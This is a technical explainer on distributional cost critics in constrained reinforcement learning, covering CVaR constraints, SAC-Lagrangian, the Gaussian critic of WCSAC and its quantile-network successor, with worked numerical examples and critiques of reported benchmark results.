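# Distributional cost critics: constraining the tail of the cost in reinforcement learning

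## Average cost, tail cost and what a distributional critic learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying actions and collecting a numerical reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, every step also carries a cost, a number that measures undesirable behaviour, and the agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its accumulated cost within a budget. Most algorithms hold the average cost to that budget, but the average can stay low while a few episodes have very high costs. Distributional cost critics address this problem. Such a critic is a learned function, in practice a neural network, that predicts the whole probability distribution of future cost, so that the constraint can apply to the high-cost tail.

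A designer could penalize every collision in the reward instead of using a separate cost, but would then have to decide in advance how much progress one collision is worth. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, describe that trade-off as hard to get right in most cases. With a budget, the designer sets the limit and the algorithm calculates how large the penalty should be.

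### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward r and a cost c for each step, a maximum episode length, and a cost budget d. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives typical values from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. In the navigation tasks, the cost of a step is the number of safety violations, while in the locomotion tasks it is 1 when the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise.

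Write C for the episode cost, the plain undiscounted sum of the costs in one complete episode, and R for the corresponding sum of rewards. The standard problem is then:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the episodes the policy might produce.

Training usually works with a discounted quantity instead. The cost return from a state s and action a is

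Z(s,a) = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where the agent takes action a first and follows its current policy afterwards, and the discount factor γ lies a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of its face value. Discounting lets one function serve for every time step of a long task, which is why Yang and colleagues adopt it, but it also means that they have to convert the budget on episode cost into an approximate discounted one.

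The usual way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The algorithm adjusts the policy π to increase L and adjusts λ, the weight on cost, to decrease L. If the average episode cost is 40 and the budget is 25, the algorithm raises λ, and the policy then gives up some reward to reduce cost. Once the average falls below 25, the algorithm lowers λ. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this update depends only on the average, so two policies with the same mean cost produce the same change in λ, however differently their costs are spread over episodes. They add that when neural networks represent the policy, the method does not guarantee that the policy meets even the average constraint.

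### Actor, critic and SAC-Lagrangian

Many of these algorithms have an actor-critic structure. The actor is the policy network, and the critic is a network that estimates the return that follows an action in a given state. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trace this structure to policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and using the result to improve it. Running either step to completion is impractical in large problems, so the two networks train side by side. The algorithm trains on random batches of past transitions stored in a replay buffer, so it can reuse data that older versions of the policy collected, whereas on-policy methods need fresh samples for each update.

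Soft actor-critic, or SAC, maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy of the policy. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, so the bonus encourages exploration. (Haarnoja and colleagues write the weight on entropy as α. It is β here, because α has another job below.)

SAC-Lagrangian adds a constraint. It began with a real robot: Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, taught a small quadruped called Minitaur to walk, and wanted it to fall less often, since standing it up again took more than 12 seconds, longer than a training episode. They limited the pitch and roll of its torso, trained a second critic for this safety term alongside the reward critic, and learned the multiplier during training. Their constraint applied in expectation at each time step. Yang and colleagues describe the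 version that later work uses as a baseline, where the constraint covers accumulated cost. The actor in this version minimises

β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s,a) + λQ_c(s,a)

averaged over states from the replay buffer. Q_r is the reward critic's estimate and Q_c is the mean-cost critic's estimate, that is, the expected value of Z(s,a). The multiplier minimises λ(d − Q_c(s,a)), with d on the discounted scale, so λ falls when the predicted cost is under budget and rises when it is over.

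SAC-Lagrangian implementations differ in details that matter. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses SAC-Lagrangian as a baseline, updates the multiplier from the costs of completed episodes, and sets a floor of zero under the cost critic. Without the floor, an actor that minimises λQ_c can exploit errors in the critic, and the predictions drifted to about −800 when the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among model-free safe methods, and lists estimation bias and the lack of formal safety guarantees as SAC-Lagrangian's weaknesses. Even with both fixed, SAC-Lagrangian would constrain only the mean cost.

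### Quantiles and CVaR

Constraining the tail requires a number that describes it. The quantile of the episode cost at level τ is the value that the cost stays at or below with probability τ. Stated exactly, so that it also covers costs that come in jumps:

F⁻¹(τ) = the smallest x for which P(C ≤ x) ≥ τ

In finance the same quantity goes by the name Value at Risk. Conditional Value at Risk, or CVaR, averages all the quantiles above a certain level:

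CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here α is the share of worst cases, so α = 0.1 gives the average cost of the worst tenth and α = 1 gives the ordinary mean. CVaR also comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000) proposed choosing portfolios by minimising it. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, label CVaR by the confidence level instead, so 0.9 in their convention is α = 0.1 here.

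Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the difference from the mean with an example. Suppose a policy runs for 100 episodes, 90 with a cost of 0 and 10 with a cost of 100 each.

| Measure of episode cost | Value | Within a budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | Yes |
| CVaR at 0.1 (average of the ten costliest episodes) | 100 | No |

The policy's average cost is well within the budget, but its tail cost is four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when the CVaR of its episode cost at level 0.1 is within the budget, so this policy is not tail-safe. Even a tail-safe policy can exceed the budget in some episodes, because the criterion limits only the average cost of the worst tenth.

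Whether the policy passes depends heavily on α. For any α of at least 0.1, the worst fraction α of episodes includes all ten expensive ones and the rest are free, so CVaR equals 10/α. It is 50 at α = 0.2 and exactly 25 at α = 0.4. At α = 0.5 it is 20, and the same policy would pass.

Constraining a quantile would be simpler, but Sarykalin and colleagues point out that a quantile doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. In the example, the quantile at level 0.9 is 0 because exactly 90% of episodes have zero cost. If the ten bad episodes had a cost of 1,000 each instead of 100, that quantile would still be 0, while CVaR at 0.1 would rise to 1,000. Sarykalin and colleagues also see an advantage in leaving out the tail, because quantile estimates are statistically more stable and CVaR can do worse on new data when the model of the tail is poor. This is a serious caveat for a learned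 critic, since large costs may be rare in its training data.

Some papers, including Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the quantile at level 1 − α. This equals the average of quantiles when the distribution is continuous, but not in the 90/10 example. There the quantile is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the "tail average" is 10, the ordinary mean. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that the average of quantiles avoids this problem for any distribution and still means "average loss in the worst 100α% cases". The problem is not unusual with safety costs that count violations, because these costs are discrete and many episodes may cost exactly zero.

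### The distributional Bellman equation

A mean-cost critic learns from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The expected cost from here must equal the immediate cost plus the discounted expected cost from the next step on:

Q_c(s,a) = E[c + γQ_c(s',a')]

where s' is the next state and a' the action the policy takes there. Training pushes the left side towards the right side, a procedure called bootstrapping because the critic's own prediction at the next step forms part of its target. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, removed the expectation. They worked with rewards, and with costs in their place the equation reads

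Z(s,a) = c + γZ(s',a')

Both sides are now random quantities, and the equals sign means that they have the same distribution. The right side's distribution is a mixture of the cost distributions at all possible next state-action pairs, weighted by the probability of each pair, then scaled by γ and shifted by the immediate cost.

Taking the average of both sides gives back the equation for the mean. The distribution also distinguishes between actions with the same average cost. Suppose two actions have no immediate cost. The first leads to a state with no further cost with probability 0.9, and to a state with a remaining cost of 100 with probability 0.1. The second always leads to a state with a remaining cost of 10. With γ = 0.99, Q_c is 9.9 for both, so the penalty λQ_c gives an actor no reason to prefer either. The CVaR at 0.1 is 99 for the first action and 9.9 for the second, so a penalty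 on CVaR favors the second.

Bootstrapping still works for a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues proved that each application of the equation shrinks the gap between any starting guess and the true distribution to at most γ times its previous size, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile. The result is weaker when the policy changes in response to the estimates. If the agent always switches to the action with the best predicted average, the averages still converge, but the distributions may not. Actor-critic methods fall between these two settings, since the critic evaluates the current policy while the actor keeps changing it.

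No network can output an arbitrary distribution. As *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions, so practical methods need an approximation with a limited number of parameters. Yang and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, compare the two main choices for cost:

- a Gaussian, the bell curve, for which the critic predicts a mean and a variance;
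- a set of quantiles, for which the critic predicts the cost at many levels τ and CVaR is the average of those in the top share α.

A Gaussian critic can underestimate the tail, as the 90/10 example shows. The costs there have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation has a CVaR at 0.1 of about 63, whereas the true value is 100. It also places more than a third of its probability below zero, although costs cannot be negative. Quantiles can fit a lopsided distribution more closely, provided that the critic estimates the upper ones well. Both kinds of critic describe the discounted cost from one state and action onwards, which differs from the cost of a complete episode.

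### Randomness in the cost and uncertainty in the critic

The spread in Z comes from randomness in the environment and in the policy. A robot may slip on one run and not on the next, and a stochastic policy may choose different actions in the same state. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) notes that a stochastic policy can produce a distribution even in a deterministic environment.

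*WCSAC* gives a small example in which an episode lasts two steps. At each step the agent either moves, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or does nothing, for neither. The budget is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 has a mean episode cost of 1.8, which is within budget, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the budget by 0.05. In the 90/10 example only a tenth of episodes exceed the budget, but each does so by 75. How often a policy exceeds its budget is separate from how far it exceeds it, and the mean cost determines neither.

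Researchers call this kind of randomness aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the task and the policy, and it remains however much data the critic has. The critic's own uncertainty, usually called epistemic, arises because the critic has learned from a limited sample, and more data should reduce it. Bellemare and colleagues stress that Z describes only the randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment.

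The two are easy to confuse because the width of the predicted distribution looks like a measure of the critic's uncertainty. If the critic has data from only 20 episodes of the 90/10 policy, there is a 12% chance that none of them was expensive. The critic would then probably learn a badly wrong distribution, packed tightly around zero and with a CVaR near zero.

One common way to estimate the critic's uncertainty is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree. Tetteh and Fleming use three cost critics with 16 quantiles each. The spread of the quantiles within one critic represents the randomness of the cost, and the standard deviation of the three CVaR estimates represents the uncertainty in those estimates. The disagreement affects only which actions the agent tries while collecting data; the policy loss uses the average of the three estimates.

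## The Gaussian cost critic of Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) is SAC-Lagrangian with a different cost critic. Where SAC-Lagrangian predicts only the mean of the cost return, WCSAC also predicts the variance, treats the distribution as a Gaussian, and requires the CVaR of that Gaussian to stay within the budget. Yang and colleagues published WCSAC in 2021. In their extension a year later, they reported finding no earlier work that applied state-of-the-art distributional methods to a cost kept separate from the reward.

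### The source of the Gaussian critic

The critic comes from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019), which dealt with reward and had no separate cost. The researchers trained simulated cars to turn left across oncoming traffic and to merge onto a highway. A collision gave a reward of −50, and a completed manoeuvre gave a positive reward that shrank with the time taken. The researchers first tried to make the driving safer by raising the collision penalty, for example to −1,000, but the cars often stopped attempting the manoeuvre. So they kept the penalty at −50 and had the policy maximise the CVaR of the return instead of its average. For a reward, the worst share α is the share with the lowest returns.

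The actor and critic both take α as an input, and each training episode uses a new random α, so one network covers a range of levels of risk aversion. In the left turn, with traffic as in training, the car collided in 15% of 100 trials at α = 1, in 2% at α = 0.6 and in none at α = 0.3 or below. In the merging task, when the other cars could drive 5 m/s faster than in training, α = 0.02 gave no collisions, but the car completed the merge in only 4% of trials. At α = 0.6, it completed the merge in 90% of trials and collided in 2%.

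The result at α = 1 is odd because that setting should maximise the average return, yet DDPG, the mean-based algorithm that Tang and colleagues built on, had no collisions in the same left turn. Some of the gap between α = 1 and α = 0.3 may therefore reflect how well the shared network learned each setting. Their theory is also narrower than the method. They prove a formula for improving the policy by following the gradient of CVaR, but the proof assumes that the policy and the environment are deterministic. Under those assumptions the return from a given state and action has no spread, so CVaR is just the mean.

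### The recursion for the variance

A critic that learns a variance by bootstrapping needs a Bellman equation for it. Start from the distributional equation, Z(s,a) = c + γZ(s',a'), then square both sides and take the average:

E[Z(s,a)²] = c² + 2γc E[Z(s',a')] + γ² E[Z(s',a')²]

Write V(s,a) for the variance of Z(s,a). A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so for a given next state and action the average of Z(s',a')² is V(s',a') + Q_c(s',a')². Subtracting Q_c(s,a)² from both sides gives the equation that both papers use:

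V(s,a) = c² − Q_c(s,a)² + 2γc E[Q_c(s',a')] + γ² E[V(s',a')] + γ² E[Q_c(s',a')²]

It looks worse than it is. Since Q_c(s,a) = c + γE[Q_c(s',a')], most of the terms cancel:

V(s,a) = γ² E[V(s',a')] + γ² Var[Q_c(s',a')]

The first term is the randomness still to come after the next step. The second is the randomness in where the next step leads.

The two actions from the discussion of the distributional Bellman equation both have a mean cost return of 9.9. The first leads to a remaining cost of 0 with probability 0.9 and of 100 with probability 0.1. Each remaining cost is fixed, so the first term is zero. The variance of Q_c(s',a') is 900, which gives V = 0.9801 × 900, or about 882, and a standard deviation of 29.7. The second action always leads to a remaining cost of 10, so its variance is zero. The critic's variance therefore distinguishes the two actions. Nothing so far depends on the Gaussian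 assumption, because the recursion holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

### Training the mean and the variance

WCSAC uses one network for the mean and another for the variance. The loss comes from the 2-Wasserstein distance, the version of the Wasserstein distance that averages the squared gaps between quantiles. For two Gaussians in one dimension, its square is

(difference of the means)² + (difference of the standard deviations)²

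so the loss splits into two parts. With Q̄ and V̄ for the targets that the two Bellman equations supply, the networks minimise

J_mean = E[(Q̄ − Q_c(s,a))²]

J_var = E[V̄ + V(s,a) − 2√(V̄ V(s,a))] = E[(√V̄ − √V(s,a))²]

The first is the ordinary loss of a mean-cost critic. The second compares standard deviations, and this causes a problem when the targets are noisy. In a continuous state space a replay buffer normally holds only one next state for each state and action, so the target comes from a single sample:

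V̄ = (c + γQ_c(s',a'))² + γ²V(s',a') − Q_c(s,a)²

For the first action above, this target is about −98 in nine samples out of ten and about 9,703 in the tenth. The average is 882, which is correct. But J_var averages the square roots of the targets, and the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. Negative targets also have no real square root, so an implementation has to handle them somehow. If it replaces them with zero, J_var is smallest at a standard deviation of about 9.9, a third of the true 29.7. The size of this bias in a trained network depends on how the network generalises between similar states, but the bias is towards too little variance, which is unsafe for a cost critic.

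### From mean and variance to CVaR

Suppose that the cost return really is Gaussian. The average of a standard Gaussian variable above a threshold z is φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. For the worst share α, the threshold satisfies 1 − Φ(z) = α. The bell curve is symmetric, so φ(z) equals φ(Φ⁻¹(α)), and scaling by the standard deviation gives

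CVaR_α(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α] × √V(s,a)

The factor in square brackets depends only on α, so the algorithm computes it once. It is zero at α = 1, where WCSAC reduces to SAC-Lagrangian. The main reason for choosing a Gaussian is that its CVaR is quick to compute. Training needs a CVaR for every state and action in every batch, and estimating each one from simulated episodes would be far too slow.

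WCSAC gives the correct factor, but Tang and colleagues print it as φ(α)/Φ(α), with α in place of its Gaussian quantile. For α between 0 and 1, that expression never exceeds 0.80, which is the correct factor for α = 0.5. If their code follows the printed formula, the setting they label α = 0.02 was close to α = 0.5.

The table applies the formula to the 90/10 distribution, with its mean of 10 and standard deviation of 30.

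| α | Factor | Gaussian CVaR | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 15.8 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 33.9 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 62.6 | 100 |

At α = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the Gaussian overstates the tail, so a policy with such costs would look more dangerous than it is. Below about α = 0.19 it understates the tail, and at α = 0.1 its estimate is more than a third too low. These errors are calculated with the exact mean and variance, so they exclude any error in the networks.

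For α = 0.1, the 90/10 distribution has the highest CVaR possible for its mean and standard deviation. In general, this maximum is the mean plus √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations. At α = 0.1 the factor is 3, so the maximum is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100. A designer could use 3 instead of 1.75 to avoid ever underestimating the tail, but would then treat every action as if its costs had this extreme shape.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian has a single peak and a light tail, but argue that this matters little in their task because the loss from a collision is bounded. The 90/10 costs are bounded too, at 100, but the error is still large because a bound doesn't help when the rare outcome is at the bound. The Gaussian version of WCSAC later failed in an experiment that Yang and colleagues designed to test it on costs with two separate peaks.

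### One training step

Before training starts, WCSAC converts the budget to the discounted scale with a formula that Yang and colleagues give in their 2022 paper:

d_γ = d × (1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ) T)

where T is the maximum episode length. With d = 15, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the discounted budget is 1.5. The formula assumes that cost arrives evenly over the episode, which, as they concede, is not strictly true.

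At each environment step the agent samples an action from its policy and stores the transition, including its cost, in the replay buffer. For each gradient step WCSAC draws a batch from the buffer and makes these updates in turn:

1. It trains two reward critics as in ordinary SAC, and uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid overestimating the reward.
2. It moves the mean-cost network towards c + γQ_c(s',a'), where a' is an action of the current policy.
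3. It moves the variance network towards the variance target.
4. It changes the actor so as to reduce β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s,a) + λCVaR_α(s,a).
5. It adjusts the entropy weight β, which keeps a minimum of randomness in the policy.
6. It adjusts the multiplier so as to reduce λ(d_γ − CVaR_α(s,a)).
7. It moves the target networks, slow copies of the critics that supply the predictions for the next step, a little towards the current ones.

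Only steps 3, 4 and 6 differ from SAC-Lagrangian. Yang and colleagues kept the mean and the variance in separate networks partly so that removing the variance network would leave SAC-Lagrangian, their baseline.

In step 4, the actor can reduce its penalty by lowering the mean cost or the spread. For the two actions with equal mean costs, WCSAC with α = 0.1 and an accurate variance gives a penalty of about 62λ for the risky action and 9.9λ for the steady one. The risky action's penalty would be 99λ under the true CVaR, so WCSAC greatly underestimates it but still correctly prefers the steady action.

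Step 6 determines how strict the whole policy becomes. Suppose that over a batch the predicted mean averages 1.2 and the predicted standard deviation averages 1.0, and the discounted budget is 1.5. SAC-Lagrangian lowers λ because 1.2 is under budget. WCSAC at α = 0.9 also lowers λ, because its estimate is about 1.4. At α = 0.5 the estimate is 2.0 and at α = 0.1 it is 2.95, so WCSAC raises λ in both cases.

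WCSAC defines a safe policy as one whose CVaR estimate is within the budget at every step of an episode, but step 6 uses a single multiplier and an average over the batch, so a low estimate in one state can offset a high one in another. The batch also contains states from the middle of episodes, some of which only older policies visited. Yang and colleagues defend this by arguing that any visited state can count as a starting state when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, and they report that it works well in practice outside those conditions too. They advise a higher learning rate for the multiplier than for the other parts, because a slow multiplier does not make the actor safe fast enough. They do not prove that the algorithm converges or guarantee safety during training.

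Yang and colleagues recommend a low entropy requirement, or none, because random actions near a hazard are risky. Their method takes the lower of two reward estimates, but it has no second cost critic to guard against underestimating the cost, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### The two-step example with a Gaussian critic

*WCSAC* illustrates the new constraint with a two-step example in which the budget is 1.95 and the policy moves with probability 0.9 at each step. The expected total cost is 1.9 if the agent moves first and 0.9 if it stays still. Both are under the budget, so a mean-cost critic would not flag the policy, which exceeds the budget with probability 0.81.

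After a first move, the remaining cost is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The Gaussian CVaR of moving first is about 1.96 at α = 0.9, 2.14 at α = 0.5 and 2.43 at α = 0.1. All three exceed the budget, so the multiplier would rise. The last two are also impossible, since no episode can cost more than 2.

Let p be the probability of a second move after a first. At α = 0.1, the true CVaR of moving first stays within the budget of 1.95 only if p is at most 0.095, but the CVaR from the Gaussian formula stays within it for any p up to about 0.22. A policy with p = 0.22 would therefore meet the constraint according to its critic, yet exceed the budget in 22% of the episodes that begin with a move. That is much better than 90%, but still more than twice the rate the constraint allows. The Gaussian critic thus errs in both directions, since it wrongly predicts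 costs above 2 when second moves are common and underestimates the CVaR when they are rare.

### The StaticEnv test

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in two navigation tasks that they built with Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. In the simpler one, StaticEnv, a small robot has to reach a fixed goal from a random starting position. It can turn and drive forwards or backwards. There is one fixed hazard, and every step inside it has a cost of 1. Each step also reduces the reward by 0.2, to encourage the robot to reach the goal quickly. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and the budget on undiscounted episode cost is 15.

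They trained each algorithm three times, with different random seeds, for 3 million steps per run. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and pooled each algorithm's 300 results, so CVaR at 0.1 is the average cost of the 30 episodes with the highest cost. WCSAC-0.9, for example, is WCSAC trained with α = 0.9. The baselines were plain SAC (which ignores cost), SAC-Lagrangian, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), an on-policy mean-cost method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

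| Policy | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 | 42.8 | 24.1 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 58.3 | 32.5 | 18.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 | 28.6 | 15.9 |
| WCSAC-0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| WCSAC-0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| WCSAC-0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

SAC-Lagrangian satisfies its mean constraint, but the tail of its cost is more than nine times the budget. This tail is worse than that of plain SAC, which drives straight through the hazard and incurs a moderate cost. WCSAC-0.1 is the only tail-safe policy in the table, and its recorded paths keep well away from the hazard, but it has the lowest return of the six.

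The costs of SAC-Lagrangian are very close to the 90/10 shape. Its 30 worst episodes have a total cost of about 4,250, and all 300 together have about 4,290, so the worst tenth accounts for 99% of the cost. For WCSAC-0.1, the worst tenth accounts for practically all of a total near 430. In both cases CVaR at 0.1 is about ten times the mean, the highest ratio possible when costs cannot be negative. WCSAC-0.1 has about a tenth of the total cost of SAC-Lagrangian, but by this measure its cost is equally concentrated in a few episodes.

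This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the tail constraint in particular. When nearly all the cost comes from rare bad episodes, anything that makes them rarer or shorter lowers both the mean and the tail. A better comparison would be SAC-Lagrangian with a much smaller budget, say 1.5. If its cost distribution kept the same shape, its CVaR at 0.1 would be about 15, and a mean-cost method would have done almost as well.

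The other two versions of WCSAC support the same conclusion. WCSAC-0.9 has to keep its CVaR at 0.9 below 15, and it ends at 4.6. WCSAC-0.5 ends at 3.6 against the same limit. Both reduce cost far more than their constraints require, so their safer tails come partly from the tail constraint and partly from excess caution. The Gaussian formula probably contributes to this caution, since it overstates CVaR at these levels for lopsided costs. But on the 90/10 distribution it overstates CVaR at 0.9 by a factor of about 1.4, and WCSAC-0.9 is below its limit by a factor of more than 3. The multiplier's reliance on old states and the rough conversion of the budget may account for some of the rest.

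The SAC-Lagrangian baseline is also weaker than it should be. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that risk aversion reduces the set of policies that satisfy the constraint, which can only lower the best achievable reward. Yet WCSAC-0.9 has twice the return of SAC-Lagrangian at less than a third of the mean cost. SAC-Lagrangian therefore did not find the best policy for its own problem, because WCSAC-0.9's policy would have been a better solution.

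The sample is also small enough for a few episodes to change the results. A robot that gets stuck in the hazard can incur a cost of nearly 1,000 in one episode, and five such episodes would be enough to produce SAC-Lagrangian's entire tail. One more such episode in the WCSAC-0.1 sample would have raised its CVaR at 0.1 by about 33 and put it far over budget. The figures also pool three trained policies, so we can't tell whether each occasionally incurred very high costs or only one performed badly. In the second task, DynamicEnv, which has several randomly placed hazards, all the constrained methods except CPO met the mean budget by the end of training, and lower values of α led to fewer violations during training.

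Yang and colleagues ran StaticEnv again for the 2022 paper, with ten seeds, 1,000 test episodes and a budget of 8. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8.04 and a CVaR at 0.5 of 13.42, while WCSAC-0.5 had 6.16 and 7.30. The mean was 23% lower and the CVaR 46% lower, so costs were less concentrated in the worst episodes. WCSAC-0.5's CVaR was also just under the budget instead of far below it, and its reward was only slightly lower, at 0.66 compared with 0.75. This is better evidence for the Gaussian critic than the larger contrast of 2021, but it covers the worst half of episodes, not the worst tenth, where the Gaussian formula is most likely to underestimate the cost.

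## The quantile cost critic and the two spy games

A mean and a variance cannot describe a cost distribution with a long tail or two peaks. In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the Gaussian critic with one that learns the quantiles of the cost return. They call this version WCSAC-IQN, after the single implicit quantile network that replaces the mean and variance networks. The algorithm gets CVaR by averaging upper quantiles instead of applying a formula. The actor, the reward critics and the multiplier work as before.

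### Quantile regression

A network that minimises squared error learns an average. To learn a quantile, it needs a loss that weighs errors differently in the two directions. Write u for the observed cost minus the estimate. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0

ρ_τ(u) = (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

At τ = 0.9, an estimate that is 10 too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 1. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, took this loss from economics, where it was already common. (Their text states the two weights the wrong way round, but their formula is correct.)

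Suppose an action leads to a cost of 0, 5, 10, 20 or 100, each with probability 0.2, and the network has to learn the 0.7 quantile.

| Estimate | Average loss at τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 21.9 |

When the estimate is between 10 and 20, two of the five costs lie above it. Raising the estimate by 1 lowers the loss by 0.7 with probability 0.4 and raises it by 0.3 with probability 0.6, so the average loss falls by 0.1. When the estimate is above 20, only one cost is still higher. Raising the estimate by 1 then lowers the loss by 0.7 with probability 0.2 and raises it by 0.3 with probability 0.8, so the average loss rises by 0.1. The loss is therefore smallest at 20. This is the quantile at level 0.7, because 80% of the costs are at or below 20 but only 60% are at or below 10. For a continuous distribution, the two effects balance where the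 probability of a cost at or below the estimate equals τ.

This loss also avoids the downward bias that noisy single-sample targets cause in the Gaussian critic's variance loss. Dabney and colleagues show that minimising a Wasserstein distance from samples can give the wrong answer in general, whereas the gradient of the quantile loss is correct on average even from a single sample. Each observed cost moves the estimate up by an amount proportional to τ if it is above the estimate, and down by an amount proportional to 1 − τ if it is below. For the action that leads to a remaining cost of 100 with probability 0.1 and no cost otherwise, the estimates for levels above 0.9 settle at 99 and those for levels below 0.9 settle at 0, given enough data. The resulting CVaR at 0.1 is 99, which is the true value, whereas the Gaussian formula gives about 62.

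### The Huber version

The slope of the quantile loss doesn't shrink as the error shrinks, so an estimate that is almost right still receives full-sized corrections. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this would hinder a neural network. They smoothed the loss near zero with the Huber function, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

H_κ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ κ

H_κ(u) = κ(|u| − κ/2) otherwise

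The quantile Huber loss multiplies H_κ(u) by the same weights, τ for an estimate that is too low and 1 − τ for one that is too high. The version in WCSAC-IQN also divides by κ, so it approaches the plain quantile loss as κ goes to zero.

The threshold κ is measured in units of cost, so its effect depends on the task. Yang and colleagues use κ = 1 in Safety Gym. In StaticEnv, their budget of 8 on the episode cost becomes 0.8 on the discounted scale, so even an error as large as the budget falls in the quadratic part of the loss. They acknowledge that the Huber loss can bias the learned distribution. *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often choose the threshold by rule of thumb or search, and proposes setting it from the amount of noise in the predicted and target quantiles.

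### From fixed levels to an implicit quantile network

The 2017 method has a fixed number N of outputs, each of which covers an equal share of the probability and estimates the quantile at the middle of that share. With N = 10 the levels are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, so a single output has to represent the whole worst tenth. The advantage of fixed levels is that repeated updates for a fixed policy provably converge. Dabney and colleagues showed that one Bellman update followed by this approximation shrinks the largest gap between two sets of quantiles to at most γ times its previous size.

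*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) makes the level an input instead. The network takes a state and a level τ between 0 and 1 and estimates the quantile at that level. To give τ enough influence, the network expands it into 64 cosine waves, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63, passes these through a small layer, and multiplies the result element by element with the features of the state. Varying τ from 0 to 1 traces out the whole distribution. The precision depends on the size of the network and the amount of training rather than on a fixed number of outputs. Dabney and colleagues left open whether the convergence proof for fixed levels extends to this design.

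A plain network of this kind can also produce quantiles in the wrong order, for example a higher cost at level 0.90 than at 0.95. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions later variants that force the quantiles to increase with the level, and a 2025 extension that learns quantiles together with expectiles, their counterparts under an asymmetric squared loss. WCSAC-IQN uses the original design. Yang and colleagues also considered training a further network to choose the levels. They accepted that this could approximate the distribution better in theory, but preferred the implicit quantile network because it had done better in earlier experiments and has fewer settings to tune.

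### Learning from pairs of quantiles

For each transition in a batch, the algorithm draws N levels τ_i for the current state and action, and N′ levels τ′_j for the next state and action, all uniformly between 0 and 1. Write Z_τ(s,a) for the network's estimate of the quantile at level τ. Each pair of levels gives a temporal-difference error, the gap between a bootstrapped target and the current prediction:

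δ_ij = c + γZ_τ′_j(s',a') − Z_τ_i(s,a)

The loss for the transition is the sum of the quantile Huber losses of all the pairs, divided by N′. The weights for each pair come from τ_i, the level of the prediction that the algorithm is correcting.

Suppose the immediate cost is 1, γ is 0.99, and the predictions for the next state at two sampled levels are 2 and 10. The targets are then 2.98 and 10.9. If the current prediction at level 0.5 is 4, one target is above it and one is below, and the two corrections cancel under the plain quantile loss. If the current prediction at level 0.9 is 8, the higher target pulls it up with weight 0.9 and the lower one pulls it down with weight 0.1, so it rises.

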